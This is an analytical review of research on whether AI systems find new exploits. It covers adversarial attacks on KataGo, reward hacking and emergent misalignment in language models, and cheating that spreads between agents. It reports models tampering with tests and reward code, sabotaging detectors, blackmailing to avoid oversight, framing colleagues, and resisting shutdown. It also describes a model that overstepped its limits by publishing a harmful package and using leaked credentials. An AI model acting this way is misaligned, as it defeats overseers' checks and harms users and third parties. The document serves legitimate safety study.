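KataGo, a program for the board game Go, certainly plans, because its developers built search into it. It plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it, with less than a sixth of the computing power used to train KataGo. The new program won over 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, but it loses to human amateurs.

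It lets KataGo build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. KataGo's search examines many continuations but uses a network to evaluate the positions where it stops. If the network wrongly treats the ring as safe, nearly all those continuations look fine. More search helps, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million positions for each move.

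One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick by studying the games. He then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. He also beat Leela Zero, another Go program. The attacking program won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against a third program, ELF OpenGo. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the attacking program's search still modeled its opponent as KataGo. But we would expect such a difference if the human understood why the trick works and the program had mostly learned how to use it on one opponent.

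KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, report that the improved KataGo never lost to the original attacker. After further training, the attacker won 92% of games with a slight variant of the same trick. The researchers then put another copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence, and in each round it played 18% of its games against the latest attacker. A new attacker with less than 5% of the defender's computing power still won 81% of its games. Replacing the network with a different type did not remove the weakness either.

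In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of levels was enough for the agent to learn a general rule. In Go, a far larger share of special games apparently taught KataGo to recognise particular rings, but not the simple fact about rings that beginners learn quickly. The results differ partly because the CoinRun researchers placed coins at random, while the attackers in Go kept searching for what the defender had missed. A system can therefore seem to have learned a general rule until an attacker searches for exceptions.

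### Does predicting a game teach its rules?

A network that predicts moves or events well may have learned the rules behind them, or a set of shortcuts that usually gives the same answers. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a way to distinguish the two. Researchers adapt a trained network to many small artificial tasks, each with only a few examples, and look at what it predicts for other inputs. If two different sequences of chess moves lead to the same position, a network that relies on the position should treat them alike in a new task, while a network that relies on surface patterns in the moves may not.

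In the best-known application, a network trained on the paths of planets predicted those paths accurately. But when the researchers adapted it to related physics problems, its answers did not match Newton's laws. It behaved as though it had learned shortcuts that worked for the original predictions.

Results in chess are more favourable. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) trained a network to imitate good moves, without any search, and tested whether it still made legal moves and adapted its strategy on four kinds of unfamiliar board. As the title indicates, the network could combine what it had learned about parts of the game in new ways. This is a modest ability, since a knight moves the same way on any board, whereas the planetary network needed to recover a force that appeared nowhere in its data. A new kind of opportunity for influence could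 resemble either case, depending on whether an agent can recognise it using rules it already knows.

### Skill without planning, and planning without skill

| System | What was new | Did competence carry over? | Did researchers find planning inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent | Position of the coin | Yes for movement, no for finding the coin | No evidence of it |
| Keys-and-chests agent | More keys than chests | Yes, but it collected useless keys | Nobody looked |
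| Sokoban agent | Vanishing walls, extra boxes, bigger boards | Partly | Yes |
| Leela's network | Rare positions that call for a sacrifice | Often not in the final move | Yes, look-ahead |
| KataGo | Large rings of stones | No | Yes, built in |

Whether we find a planner inside a system doesn't establish whether the system will cope with new situations. The CoinRun agent kept its skill when the coin moved, and a habit explains its behaviour well, so goal-free behaviour can stay competent outside the situations that shaped it. KataGo has an explicit aim and a powerful search, yet it failed in positions that a beginner can handle.

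The claim about novel opportunities is narrower than that, because it concerns new kinds of means. None of these experiments offered one. The coin, the keys and the boxes were familiar objects that behaved in familiar ways, and no agent could act outside the rules of its game. Only the keys resembled a source of influence. So these results neither confirm nor refute the claim.

The Sokoban network suggests that a goal and a planner would not be enough for an agent to use a new kind of opportunity. The network plans by extending paths across the floor and stopping them at obstacles. If a level contained a lever that opened a wall, the network could not extend a path through the closed wall, so it would probably leave the lever unused, however useful the shortcut was. To plan around the lever, it would first need to represent what the lever does.

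Researchers could test this by adding a crowbar to the keys-and-chests maze. In some training levels, the agent would see a crowbar break open crates, but get no reward for it. Later it would find a crowbar in a maze full of chests and have no keys. An agent with only a habit of collecting keys would have no reason to pick up the crowbar, unless its key detector also responded to crowbars. An agent that plans, and had learned what crowbars do, could use one to open every chest.

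## Do language models that learn one exploit go on to find others?

In a rough counterpart to the crowbar test, researchers teach a language model to cheat in a minor way, then give it a chance to gain something by different means. The cheating is usually reward hacking, scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to capture. For example, a model asked to write a program might tamper with the tests so that a broken program passes.

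In an early experiment in 2024, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks it could cheat at, which began with flattering users and ended with altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. Then they gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model rewrote this code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, although it had never been trained to do so. A model that wasn't trained on the series never did so in 100,000 attempts. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, note that neither later training against cheating nor training for harmlessness eliminated the behaviour.

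The comparison is good evidence that practising some exploits made the model more likely to use another. But the model used the new exploit only about once in 730 attempts, and that exploit resembled the last one it had practised, since both involved editing a file so that its work would score better.

### From faulty code to framing a colleague

Later experiments tested for changes in behavior much further from the training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful answers about 20% of the time. They called this effect emergent misalignment. They also trained a control model on requests where users said they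 needed the insecure code for teaching, and it showed no such change on the same questions.

This result shows that training a model on one narrow kind of behaviour can change what it does in situations that look nothing like the training. It is not an example of influence-seeking, because a model gains nothing by praising Nazis.

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor et al., 2025) is more relevant to whether models find new exploits. It trained models on about a thousand examples of harmless cheating at short tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. The models went on to prefer less knowledgeable graders and to write reward functions that gave themselves top marks. GPT-4.1 also fantasised about becoming a dictator and tried to avoid being shut down. Choosing an ignorant grader is a way to get a high score that none of the training examples involved.

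In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported similar effects from reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's real training. They first told the model about some ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through invented documents. As it learned to cheat, it also cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals more often. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

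*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the effect in an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. The training used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so an honest solution would fail. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. One follow-up test offers a new way to gain influence. The model works as a trading assistant at an investment firm. It learns from emails that the board will expand the AI trading programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it can invent a violation. In another test, the model can use blackmail to stop the company from introducing a system that could detect misalignment.

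Jose and Stastny averaged the results of these two tests with eight ratings of the model's behaviour in simulated conversations. The average rose as models began to cheat but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat, so the programming problems alone did not cause the change.

Other attempts have had mixed results. In a similar 2026 experiment on Olmo and GPT-OSS models, nearly all the models learned to cheat if their instructions described how, but they did not consistently become misaligned. The most striking results came from a small Olmo model that had been trained on invented documents about the cheats. After further training, it framed a colleague in 65% of tests in one run and 39% in another. GPT-OSS-120b, a much larger model, barely changed when it learned to cheat from instructions.

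### What could carry a model from one exploit to another?

At least four explanations could account for these results, and they predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Where should the behaviour spread? | What would count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| A general goal, such as a high score | Wherever the model can tell what will score well | Bad behaviour where there is nothing to score |
| A persona learned from human text | Wherever that character would behave badly | Cheating that spreads with no change of character |
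| Surface similarity | Situations that look like the training | Bad behaviour with no cues in common |
| An aim worked out in the model's reasoning | Wherever the reasoning finds a way to finish the task | The same behaviour after someone removes the reasoning |

More than one of them may be true of the same model. In particular, a model may adopt a persona only in response to certain cues.

Mallen defines reward-seekers by their general goal of getting a high score. That goal would explain why a model picks an ignorant grader, but it doesn't explain why a model praises Nazis, since such praise scored no points in training or testing.

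An experiment with GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 tested this explanation more directly. Researchers trained the two models with reinforcement learning alone, on a wide range of coding tasks that called for many different cheats, without telling them beforehand how to cheat. Afterwards, the models also cheated more often in unfamiliar tests, sometimes by methods that were new to them. In one test, the researchers expected a model to cheat by getting more processors than it was allowed, but it mainly cheated by doing long calculations before the clock started. That method would follow from an aim of getting a fast time, not from a drive to gather resources.

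However, the improvement was very uneven. The models often tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped. In a maze test, they could have found and read the file that calculated their reward. They rarely looked for it, though they did well the few times they found it. The researchers' best guess is that the models had learned a set of cheats and a mild tendency to use them, rather than a general drive for reward. They acknowledge that longer or better training might have produced such a drive.

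The same two models showed almost no misalignment in Anthropic's tests, although both became emergently misaligned when the researchers trained them on written examples of bad behaviour. So a model can learn to find some new exploits without becoming generally malicious.

### The villain in the network

Most of the evidence for personas comes from Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Every kind of bad advice made the model misaligned on 44 unrelated questions, while good advice in the same areas did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when someone who needed quick money asked it for ideas.

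Reinforcement learning had the same effect on another model, o3-mini, when a grader rewarded wrong answers. A score contains far less information than a written answer and can't describe a malicious character, so Wang and colleagues suspect that training strengthened something the model already represented.

They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many simpler features. Out of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most on the test questions. They then adjusted these one at a time and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective corresponded to a toxic character. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the badly trained models behave better. Some versions of o3-mini also mentioned such characters in their written reasoning, including a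 "bad boy" persona.

This is much better evidence than a resemblance between a model's answers and a villain's, because changing the feature changed the behaviour. But it applies mainly to training on bad advice. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

An experiment by Jose and Stastny extends the evidence to reward hacking. They wrote roughly 19,000 fictional documents in which models that cheat also prefer consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. Learning to cheat made a model trained on these documents clearly more consequentialist in its ethical answers, but it had not affected the answers of an ordinary model. No test of the model's code depended on ethics, so a goal of passing tests can't explain the change. The model had associated cheating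 with a kind of character that also favors consequentialism, so learning to cheat brought out the consequentialism too.

A model that adopts a persona may still have a goal. A writer continuing a story about a schemer who meets an unfamiliar opportunity has to work out what would help the schemer, and a model playing that character may have to do the same. The character's aim would then guide the model's choices while it plays the part, even if the model has no aim outside it. But much of what a villain says can be put together from stock phrases and stock crimes, without any aim. For example, suggesting a bank robbery to someone short of money takes very little planning.

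### Fishing trips and Python strings

Personas can also depend on superficial cues. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes. Every fish dish contained something poisonous, and every other dish was safe. Afterwards, the model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned the maritime industry. Similarly, it gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

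They found the same pattern with insecure code. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25% of the time when instructed to put its answer in a coding template. In other tests, such a template still brought out misalignment after further training on 10,000 ordinary conversations. Wang and colleagues had reported that 200 harmless examples could fully suppress the misalignment from insecure code, but their test questions may have lacked the cues that bring it out.

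These results support the premise that behaviour learned without a goal depends on familiar cues. But the cues were much broader than the training examples, and the model's responses went well beyond poisoning a recipe. A cue can therefore determine when a persona appears without limiting what the persona does. If cheating on code tied a scheming persona to the cue "someone is about to check my work", the model would encounter that cue in many new situations.

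### What permission changes

Inoculation prompting helps to separate the explanations because it changes very little about the training. Developers add an instruction that permits the cheating. One of Jose and Stastny's prompts includes the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still learns to cheat and earns reward for it, but cheating is no longer disobedient.

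In Anthropic's 2025 study, giving the model permission to cheat (inoculation) reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. Jose and Stastny's inoculated models scored about the same on the misalignment tests as models that never learned to cheat. If practice at cheating were enough to cause the wider misalignment, permission should have made little difference, because the inoculated models had just as much practice.

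The persona explanation predicts this result well. A helpful assistant would cheat on a test if its instructions allowed it, so rewarding permitted cheating needn't strengthen a dishonest character. But a general goal could also explain the result. A wish for a high score would explain why a model cheats against its users' intentions. If the instructions allow cheating, the model can cheat simply by following them, so training may put less pressure on it to develop that wish. Because inoculation fits both explanations, researchers also have to test situations where there is nothing to score. Misalignment there favours the persona explanation.

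If generalization instead depends on surface similarity, the permission itself could become a cue, and the model would behave well in tests only because they leave that sentence out. Dubiński and colleagues checked this with three sets of training examples, including one of obvious lies. Putting the permission back brought out misalignment that went beyond the training examples, as did harmless instructions of a similar form and even instructions with the opposite meaning. They also found that GPT-4.1 trained on Betley's control data, which consists of insecure code for teaching, became misaligned when a question mentioned an educational purpose.

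Some of the benefit of inoculation therefore comes from confining the persona to certain cues instead of preventing it. It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from this in reinforcement learning, because Dubiński and colleagues trained their models on written examples. The hidden misalignment was generally lower when the examples came from the model itself or included reasoning, but it did not disappear.

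Jose and Stastny also tried to give the permission in advance. Before training the model to cheat, they trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then described reward hacking favorably and argued for this view in debates. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its four runs had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

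They suggest that the documents changed the model's statements about cheating but left in place an older association between cheating and bad character, learned from its original training data. The documents may even have strengthened that association. This fits the success of the documents about consequentialism, which only had to create a new association. It is also a reason to doubt a model's own account of what it has learned. However, the experiment used a single model and relatively few documents, so a much larger effort might remove the older association.

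Jose and Stastny report that an earlier replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation. Researchers also tried the opposite treatment on GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, telling them partway through training that cheating was evil and that they must never do it. The models cheated less for a short time and then resumed, without becoming more misaligned. If cheating against orders always strengthened a villainous persona, the treatment should have made them more misaligned.

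### Does the reasoning decide?

The reasoning a model writes before it acts sometimes contains an aim. In the reinforcement learning experiment, GPT-OSS-120b often thought about how to solve a problem, noted that it could cheat instead, and then considered several ways to cheat. This aim is a task goal, and it can lead the model to methods that training never rewarded.

Written reasoning can also accompany a habit without controlling it. After its reasoning was deleted, an Olmo model that had learned to cheat could no longer solve the problems, but it still cheated correctly in all 20 samples. A practised exploit, like a practised lever press, can apparently continue without any thought of its result. The experiment didn't test new exploits, for which reasoning is more likely to matter.

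A model can also act without stating its reasons. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. So if a model doesn't state an aim, that is weak evidence that it has none, especially if its training penalized stating one.

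### What counts as new to a model that has read everything?

Reinforcement learning on code never rewarded Jose and Stastny's models for framing a colleague, but framing a rival to get ahead is a common plot in fiction, as is blackmail. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic believes Claude's blackmail in earlier tests originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and wanting to preserve itself.

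A model may know a tactic from stories but never have seen the circumstances in which it would work. This is probably true of the trading test. The model has read about framing people, but it has to connect the idea with the firm's emails, its compliance rules and the board's decision. It could make some of these connections out of a habit of continuing familiar stories. The test can't show whether the model also compared the expected results of its actions.

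A model can exploit a game even when its prompt doesn't reveal what the game tests. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted a set of simple grid games from 2017 for language models. They told the models only what the grid looked like, which symbol they controlled and which moves were available, partly so that the models would not recognize the games. In one game, the agent is supposed to race around a circuit and collects points by stepping onto arrows. GPT-5-mini, which had not been trained on the game, soon began stepping on and off a single arrow. It noticed in its reasoning that it was going back and forth, but it carried on.

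There are simpler explanations for this than the discovery of an exploit. The model had probably read the story of a boat that circles for points instead of finishing its race, which is a standard example of reward hacking. It could also have been repeating whatever had just brought points, much as *E. coli* keeps swimming while its food becomes more concentrated. Behavior in these games can also be a poor guide to a model's motives. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well in a game that tests whether an agent accepts being interrupted, but it had mistaken the interruption symbol for an object to collect.

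A better test would use an invented connection between an action and the influence it brings. Researchers could write a long handbook for an imaginary company, including a rule that whoever last waters a certain plant each month decides which AI model the staff will consult. No novel or office manual contains this rule. They could give the handbook to two assistants that are both able to water the plant, one that had learned to cheat on code and one that had trained on the same problems with the cheats removed. If the first assistant watered the plant much more often than the second at the end of the month, and stopped when the researchers changed the rule, neither practice nor a remembered tactic would explain the difference.

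A remembered character could still have led the assistant to water the plant, if the assistant read the rule and worked out that a schemer would do so. But then it would have chosen the action for its expected result, and so would have used a goal representation. That goal would have come from human text rather than from a reward for gaining influence. The claim that new kinds of means require a goal doesn't depend on where the goal comes from, but the source matters a lot for safety, because removing every reward for gaining influence would not remove the character.

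### How good are the experiments?

Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of behaviour that could contribute to a loss of human control. Three of the researchers rated whether each study measured what it was supposed to measure, covered it fully, and gave results likely to hold in real use. They judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports the risk but has serious limitations. This rating is not an estimate of how likely the risk is. No study received the top rating for how likely its results were to hold in real use.

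They consider Denison's result striking but note that the researchers deliberately built a series of opportunities for increasingly serious cheating, which ordinary training might not contain. They are more critical of the study by Betley and colleagues, suspecting that some of the behaviour might be random or inconsistent. That criticism seems too strong given the work at OpenAI, because random behaviour would not respond so consistently to a single internal feature.

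Their criticism of shutdown tests also applies to the trading test. In one of the studies they reviewed, a harmful action was the model's only way to preserve its goal, so the model may have treated the scenario as a puzzle. Similarly, the trading assistant reads in its emails exactly what would expand the AI programme. A test where the model had to discover this itself would give better evidence of whether it can find new openings.

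The review covers studies found by August 2025, so it leaves out Anthropic's November study and everything since. Uuk and colleagues also warn that striking positive results attract more attention than negative ones. There is some support for this, because several earlier teams reportedly tried to produce emergent misalignment by rewarding cheating, failed, and never published their results.

### Cheating on real systems

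The newest evidence comes from models in wide use. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, although it had in rare cases tried to game its grading during training. Evidently, a model can try to game its grading without sabotaging oversight at every opportunity.

Real incidents show more about how models use new means. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude overstepped. It used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and reached data that was supposed to require a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal. Each action removed an obstacle to the task at hand, and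 none clearly required a lasting desire for influence.

The same is true of more serious incidents that Anthropic analysed in September 2026. In one, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a secret from a target machine. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the internet open. The model decided to publish a harmful software package in a public repository, which required an account and therefore an email address. It tried to find money to pay for a phone number, which it would use to register an email address. When that failed, it found a free email service. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

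The model may have known each step from text about computer security. But it looked for money only because it needed a phone number, and it stopped looking once another email service would do. This is strong evidence that it was pursuing a task goal, because a model with a habit of gathering money would have kept looking. It is also a clear example of a system trying to get resources that nobody had offered it, in a setting that, according to its instructions, did not exist.

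The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite plenty of evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic reran it from various points in the exercise with edited evidence. When the edits made it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, it mentioned possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Apparently the stated belief was partly a justification for continuing the task. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

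Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task, and none tried to hide what it had done. Biased reasoning of this kind did not become more common during reinforcement learning, so Anthropic could not trace the behaviour to a reward for it. Adding more training tasks aimed at alignment made such reasoning less common, which suggests that it depends partly on how developers train a model. In a separate set of case studies, however, Anthropic describes models that went against a user's instructions for reasons of their own, such as protecting another model or steering a human colleague. These cases don't fit a model that only pursues its task, since protecting another model does not help finish the task. Either a persona learned from stories about AI or a standing goal could explain that behaviour, and the two would lead to different behaviour in a situation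 that no story resembles.

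## Can repeated selection find new openings that no single system looks for?

A population of AI systems can end up exploiting an opening that none of its members was looking for. This can happen if one copy among many stumbles on the opening and the result makes that copy's behaviour more common. Such selection continues as developers retrain models, companies replace products, and AI agents copy each other's work. The claim that a system needs a goal to exploit new openings assumes that selection has stopped by the time an opening appears, so that a system with fixed habits does nothing useful unless one of its cues applies.

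### A million chances at one in a million

Suppose each trial has a one-in-a-million chance of finding an opening. The chance that a million independent trials all miss is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one finds an opening is about 63%. With three million trials, that chance is about 95%.

Now suppose the opening takes two steps, each with a one-in-a-million chance per trial, and the first brings no gain by itself. If both have to happen in the same trial, the chance of finding the opening is one in a trillion per trial, and only about one in a million over a million trials. If the first step does bring a gain by itself, selection can copy it to every system before any system takes the second. Another million trials then have a 63% chance of completing the opening.

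| Steps needed | Average wait if every step pays | Average wait if only the last step pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million trials | 1 million trials |
| 2 | 2 million trials | 1 trillion trials |
| 3 | 3 million trials | 1 million trillion trials |

The last column somewhat understates the chances, because a step that brings no gain may also do no harm. If a system that has taken the first step gets a thousand more trials before something replaces it, the chance of finding a two-step opening in a million trials rises to about 0.1%.

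Fast copying and trials that need few resources shorten the wait for a new opening. At one attempt a day, a single system needs about 2,700 years to make a million attempts, while a million copies need one day. If only one system in a hundred has picked up the first step, the wait for the second is a hundred times longer than if all of them had.

However, copies of one AI model are not independent trials. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being able to find a certain opening and, if it can, finds it once in a thousand attempts. The average chance per attempt is one in a million. If the attempts were independent, a million of them would have a 63% chance of finding the opening at least once. With copies of one model, the chance is only 0.1%, because if one copy is unable to find the opening, they all are.

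But a language model's attempts are much better informed than random changes. The model that Denison and colleagues trained on a series of cheats rewrote its own reward code about once in 730 attempts. At that rate, a thousand attempts would have about a 75% chance of including at least one success. The model may well have had a task goal during the successful attempts. Even so, if rewriting the code raised its reward, further training could make this rare act common, even if the model never planned for that.

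### Ten days to a 10,000-fold increase

Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016), in *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, let *E. coli* spread across a 120 by 60 cm plate. The outer parts of the plate contained no antibiotic. The first band inwards contained three times the dose of trimethoprim that normally stops the bacteria growing, and each later band contained ten times as much as the one before, up to 3,000 times the normal limit. The bacteria swam inwards until they reached a band where they couldn't grow. They stayed at its edge until a mutant appeared that could grow there, and its descendants then fanned out to the next edge.

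The bacteria reached the band with the most trimethoprim in 10 days, and samples from that band tolerated 10,000 times as much of the drug as the original strain. With ciprofloxacin, they took 12 days and became 100,000 times as resistant. *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance* describes a similar experiment with ampicillin, in which the bacteria reached the highest dose within 9 days.

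Baym and colleagues also removed the gradual increases in dose. When the strongest dose came directly after the drug-free area, the bacteria never got across. Adding one band of intermediate strength let them through, though with more difficulty if that band was too strong. The two columns of waiting times reflect the same difference. A partly resistant mutant gains nothing if it still can't enter the next band, but an intermediate band gives it room to multiply, and one of its many descendants can then acquire the next mutation.

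The most common mutations affected the protein that trimethoprim attacks, but others disabled genes that biologists did not normally connect with the drug. So selection can produce new solutions without foresight. Still, the researchers had laid out the steps, and each band posed the same problem with a higher dose of the drug.

Some of the most resistant bacteria appeared behind the advancing front, where their relatives had already used up the food, and stayed trapped there. When the researchers moved a few of them ahead of the front, they grew at doses that the bacteria at the front couldn't survive. So a better tactic spreads only if it appears where there is still something to gain.

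### Fifteen years next to a meal

Nobody designed a series of steps for the bacteria in Richard Lenski's long-running experiment. In 1988, Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same strain. Every day, his group moves a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid. The liquid contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and about twelve times as many molecules of citrate, which they normally can't use when oxygen is present. The citrate is there because the group uses a 1950 recipe written for another purpose.

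*The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011), a thesis that includes the 2008 paper announcing the result, reports that each population went through billions of mutations, enough to include every ordinary one-letter change to its DNA many times over. For more than 30,000 generations, none of them used the citrate. By generation 31,500, after about 15 years, one population contained a few cells that could use it. Their descendants got better at using it, took over most of the population by about generation 33,000, and made the population several times larger.

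Lenski's group freezes samples every 500 generations, so Blount could revive earlier bacteria and let them evolve again. He found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples occasionally produced them. Some earlier mutation must therefore have made the ability more likely to evolve. That mutation can't have spread because of its effect on citrate use, since the bacteria couldn't yet use citrate.

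Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, offer an explanation for the delay. *E. coli* already has a gene for bringing citrate into the cell, but the gene is normally inactive when oxygen is present. The first step was a duplication that placed a copy of the gene next to a switch that works in oxygen. This gave an advantage of only about 2% in the strain where it happened, and about 1% when Leon and colleagues added it to the original strain, which is close to the smallest benefit they could measure. So the first step may have been slightly beneficial from the beginning, but other mutations improved growth on glucose by more and outcompeted it.

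Those improvements made the opening harder to reach. The first step harmed 11 of the 23 later strains that Leon and colleagues tested, cutting fitness by more than 20% in five of them. The step became useful again only after further mutations. By then the easy improvements on glucose had mostly run out, so a small advantage was more likely to survive.

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, got the same ability to grow on citrate far sooner. They gave the bacteria citrate with little or no other food and left them for a week or more at a time. Once the other food was gone, only a citrate user could keep growing. They isolated 46 independent citrate users. The first mutations took as few as 12 generations, and the later improvements took 100. Even Lenski's original strain, with the same low levels of glucose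 and citrate, produced a citrate user in 63 days.

Van Hofwegen and colleagues conclude that the long wait was an artefact of Lenski's conditions. This doesn't contradict Blount's finding that history mattered under those conditions, but it shows how much the wait depends on what else selection favors. Van Hofwegen and colleagues also tried a strain without the transporter gene, and it never produced a citrate user. Repeated selection produced citrate users by putting an existing gene to a new use, and more trials did not help when that gene was missing.

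### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

A behaviour can spread between AI agents without being inherited, because they can read each other's work. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) measured how cheating spreads this way in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained small models on documents about a software testing tool, then rewarded them for programs that passed its tests. The models learned to cheat: one mostly added a configuration file that reported failed tests as passed, and another mostly ended the test run early and signalled success.

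Hu and colleagues then gave other models a new task, along with some programs that a cheating model had written for different tasks. The table shows how often these models cheated after seeing five such programs.

| Model that saw the programs | Source used the configuration file | Source used the early exit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.2% | 12.1% |
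| Claude Opus 5 | 15.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The configuration file probably spread more easily because it looks like part of a normal test setup. GPT-5.5's figures were low, but when it could see why its program had failed and try again, it cheated on up to a quarter of the tasks it had first failed. Cheating also spread through a shared memory of past work. It spread through plans too, because models that had learned to cheat while writing programs recommended the same tricks when asked to plan for another model.

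To see whether cheating would outlast its source, the researchers set up chains in which each agent learned from the passing programs of the agent before it. While cheating is rare, each link in the chain multiplies its share of the passing programs by

R = kθ / u

Here k is the number of programs an agent sees, θ is the chance that it cheats after seeing exactly one hacked program among them, and u is its success rate when it sees none. If k is 5, θ is 5% and u is 80%, then R is about 0.3, and cheating dies out. If harder tasks lower u to 20%, R rises to 1.25. Cheating would then grow from 1% of passing programs to around 9% in ten links because there are fewer honest solutions to copy, even though the agents are no more willing to cheat.

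For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks, the estimated R was above 1 when the hacked code came with comments defending it, and cheating did increase along the chain. The comments also became more common and more persuasive. After seeing five programs from the sixth agent in such a chain, Qwen3-235B cheated on 83% of the tasks it had initially failed, compared with 16% after seeing five from the original source. Nobody had rewarded the agents for writing persuasive comments. Selection could explain the change, because a comment that persuades the next agent to copy a program gets copied too. But Gemini may also have made the comments more persuasive on purpose, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

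Another of these experiments measured influence directly. A managing agent looked at the earlier programs and test results of four coding agents, then assigned each task to one of them. Several managing agents chose the cheating coder more often than they chose an honest version of the same model put in its place. The cheating coder had learned to cheat while working alone, so its training had never included gaining influence by attracting work from a manager. It gained this influence whether or not it had a goal of doing so.

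This counts against the strictest version of the claim, but the coder only repeated an old habit, which worked because the manager trusted test results. If the manager had relied on something else, such as clear documentation, the coder couldn't have adjusted. The researchers also knew the tricks in advance. Their results are strong evidence that an exploit can spread between agents without a central plan, but they don't show a population discovering a new one.

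### Choosing products and firms

There is less evidence about selection among whole products. Suppose a company releases a new version of the office assistant every month and builds on whichever version people consult most. One version happens to tidy up settings files, and sometimes removes a rival from the file that determines which AI model the staff consult. Its usage figures rise, so the developers keep it and may train the next version on its records. No person or model has to notice that removing the rival raised the figures.

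This story is conjecture, and it is less likely than it sounds. A monthly release gives only twelve trials a year, and if the edits raised usage by 2%, a better design or a lower price could easily hide the effect, much as bacteria that grew better on glucose crowded out those that had taken the first step towards using citrate. Selection would have far more variants to act on if every customer's assistant had its own instructions and memories, and people copied the successful ones. The simulated arithmetic market, in which terse prompts displaced the others within 25 rounds, shows that selection among prompts can work quickly, but that market steadily rewarded one simple change.

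In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues expect selection among firms to favor those that let AI systems make decisions over those that insist on close human oversight. A human expert takes years to train, while another copy of an AI system needs only computing power. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, but have few similar obligations for AI. And if people expect machines to take over a profession, they have less reason to train for it, which makes the takeover more likely.

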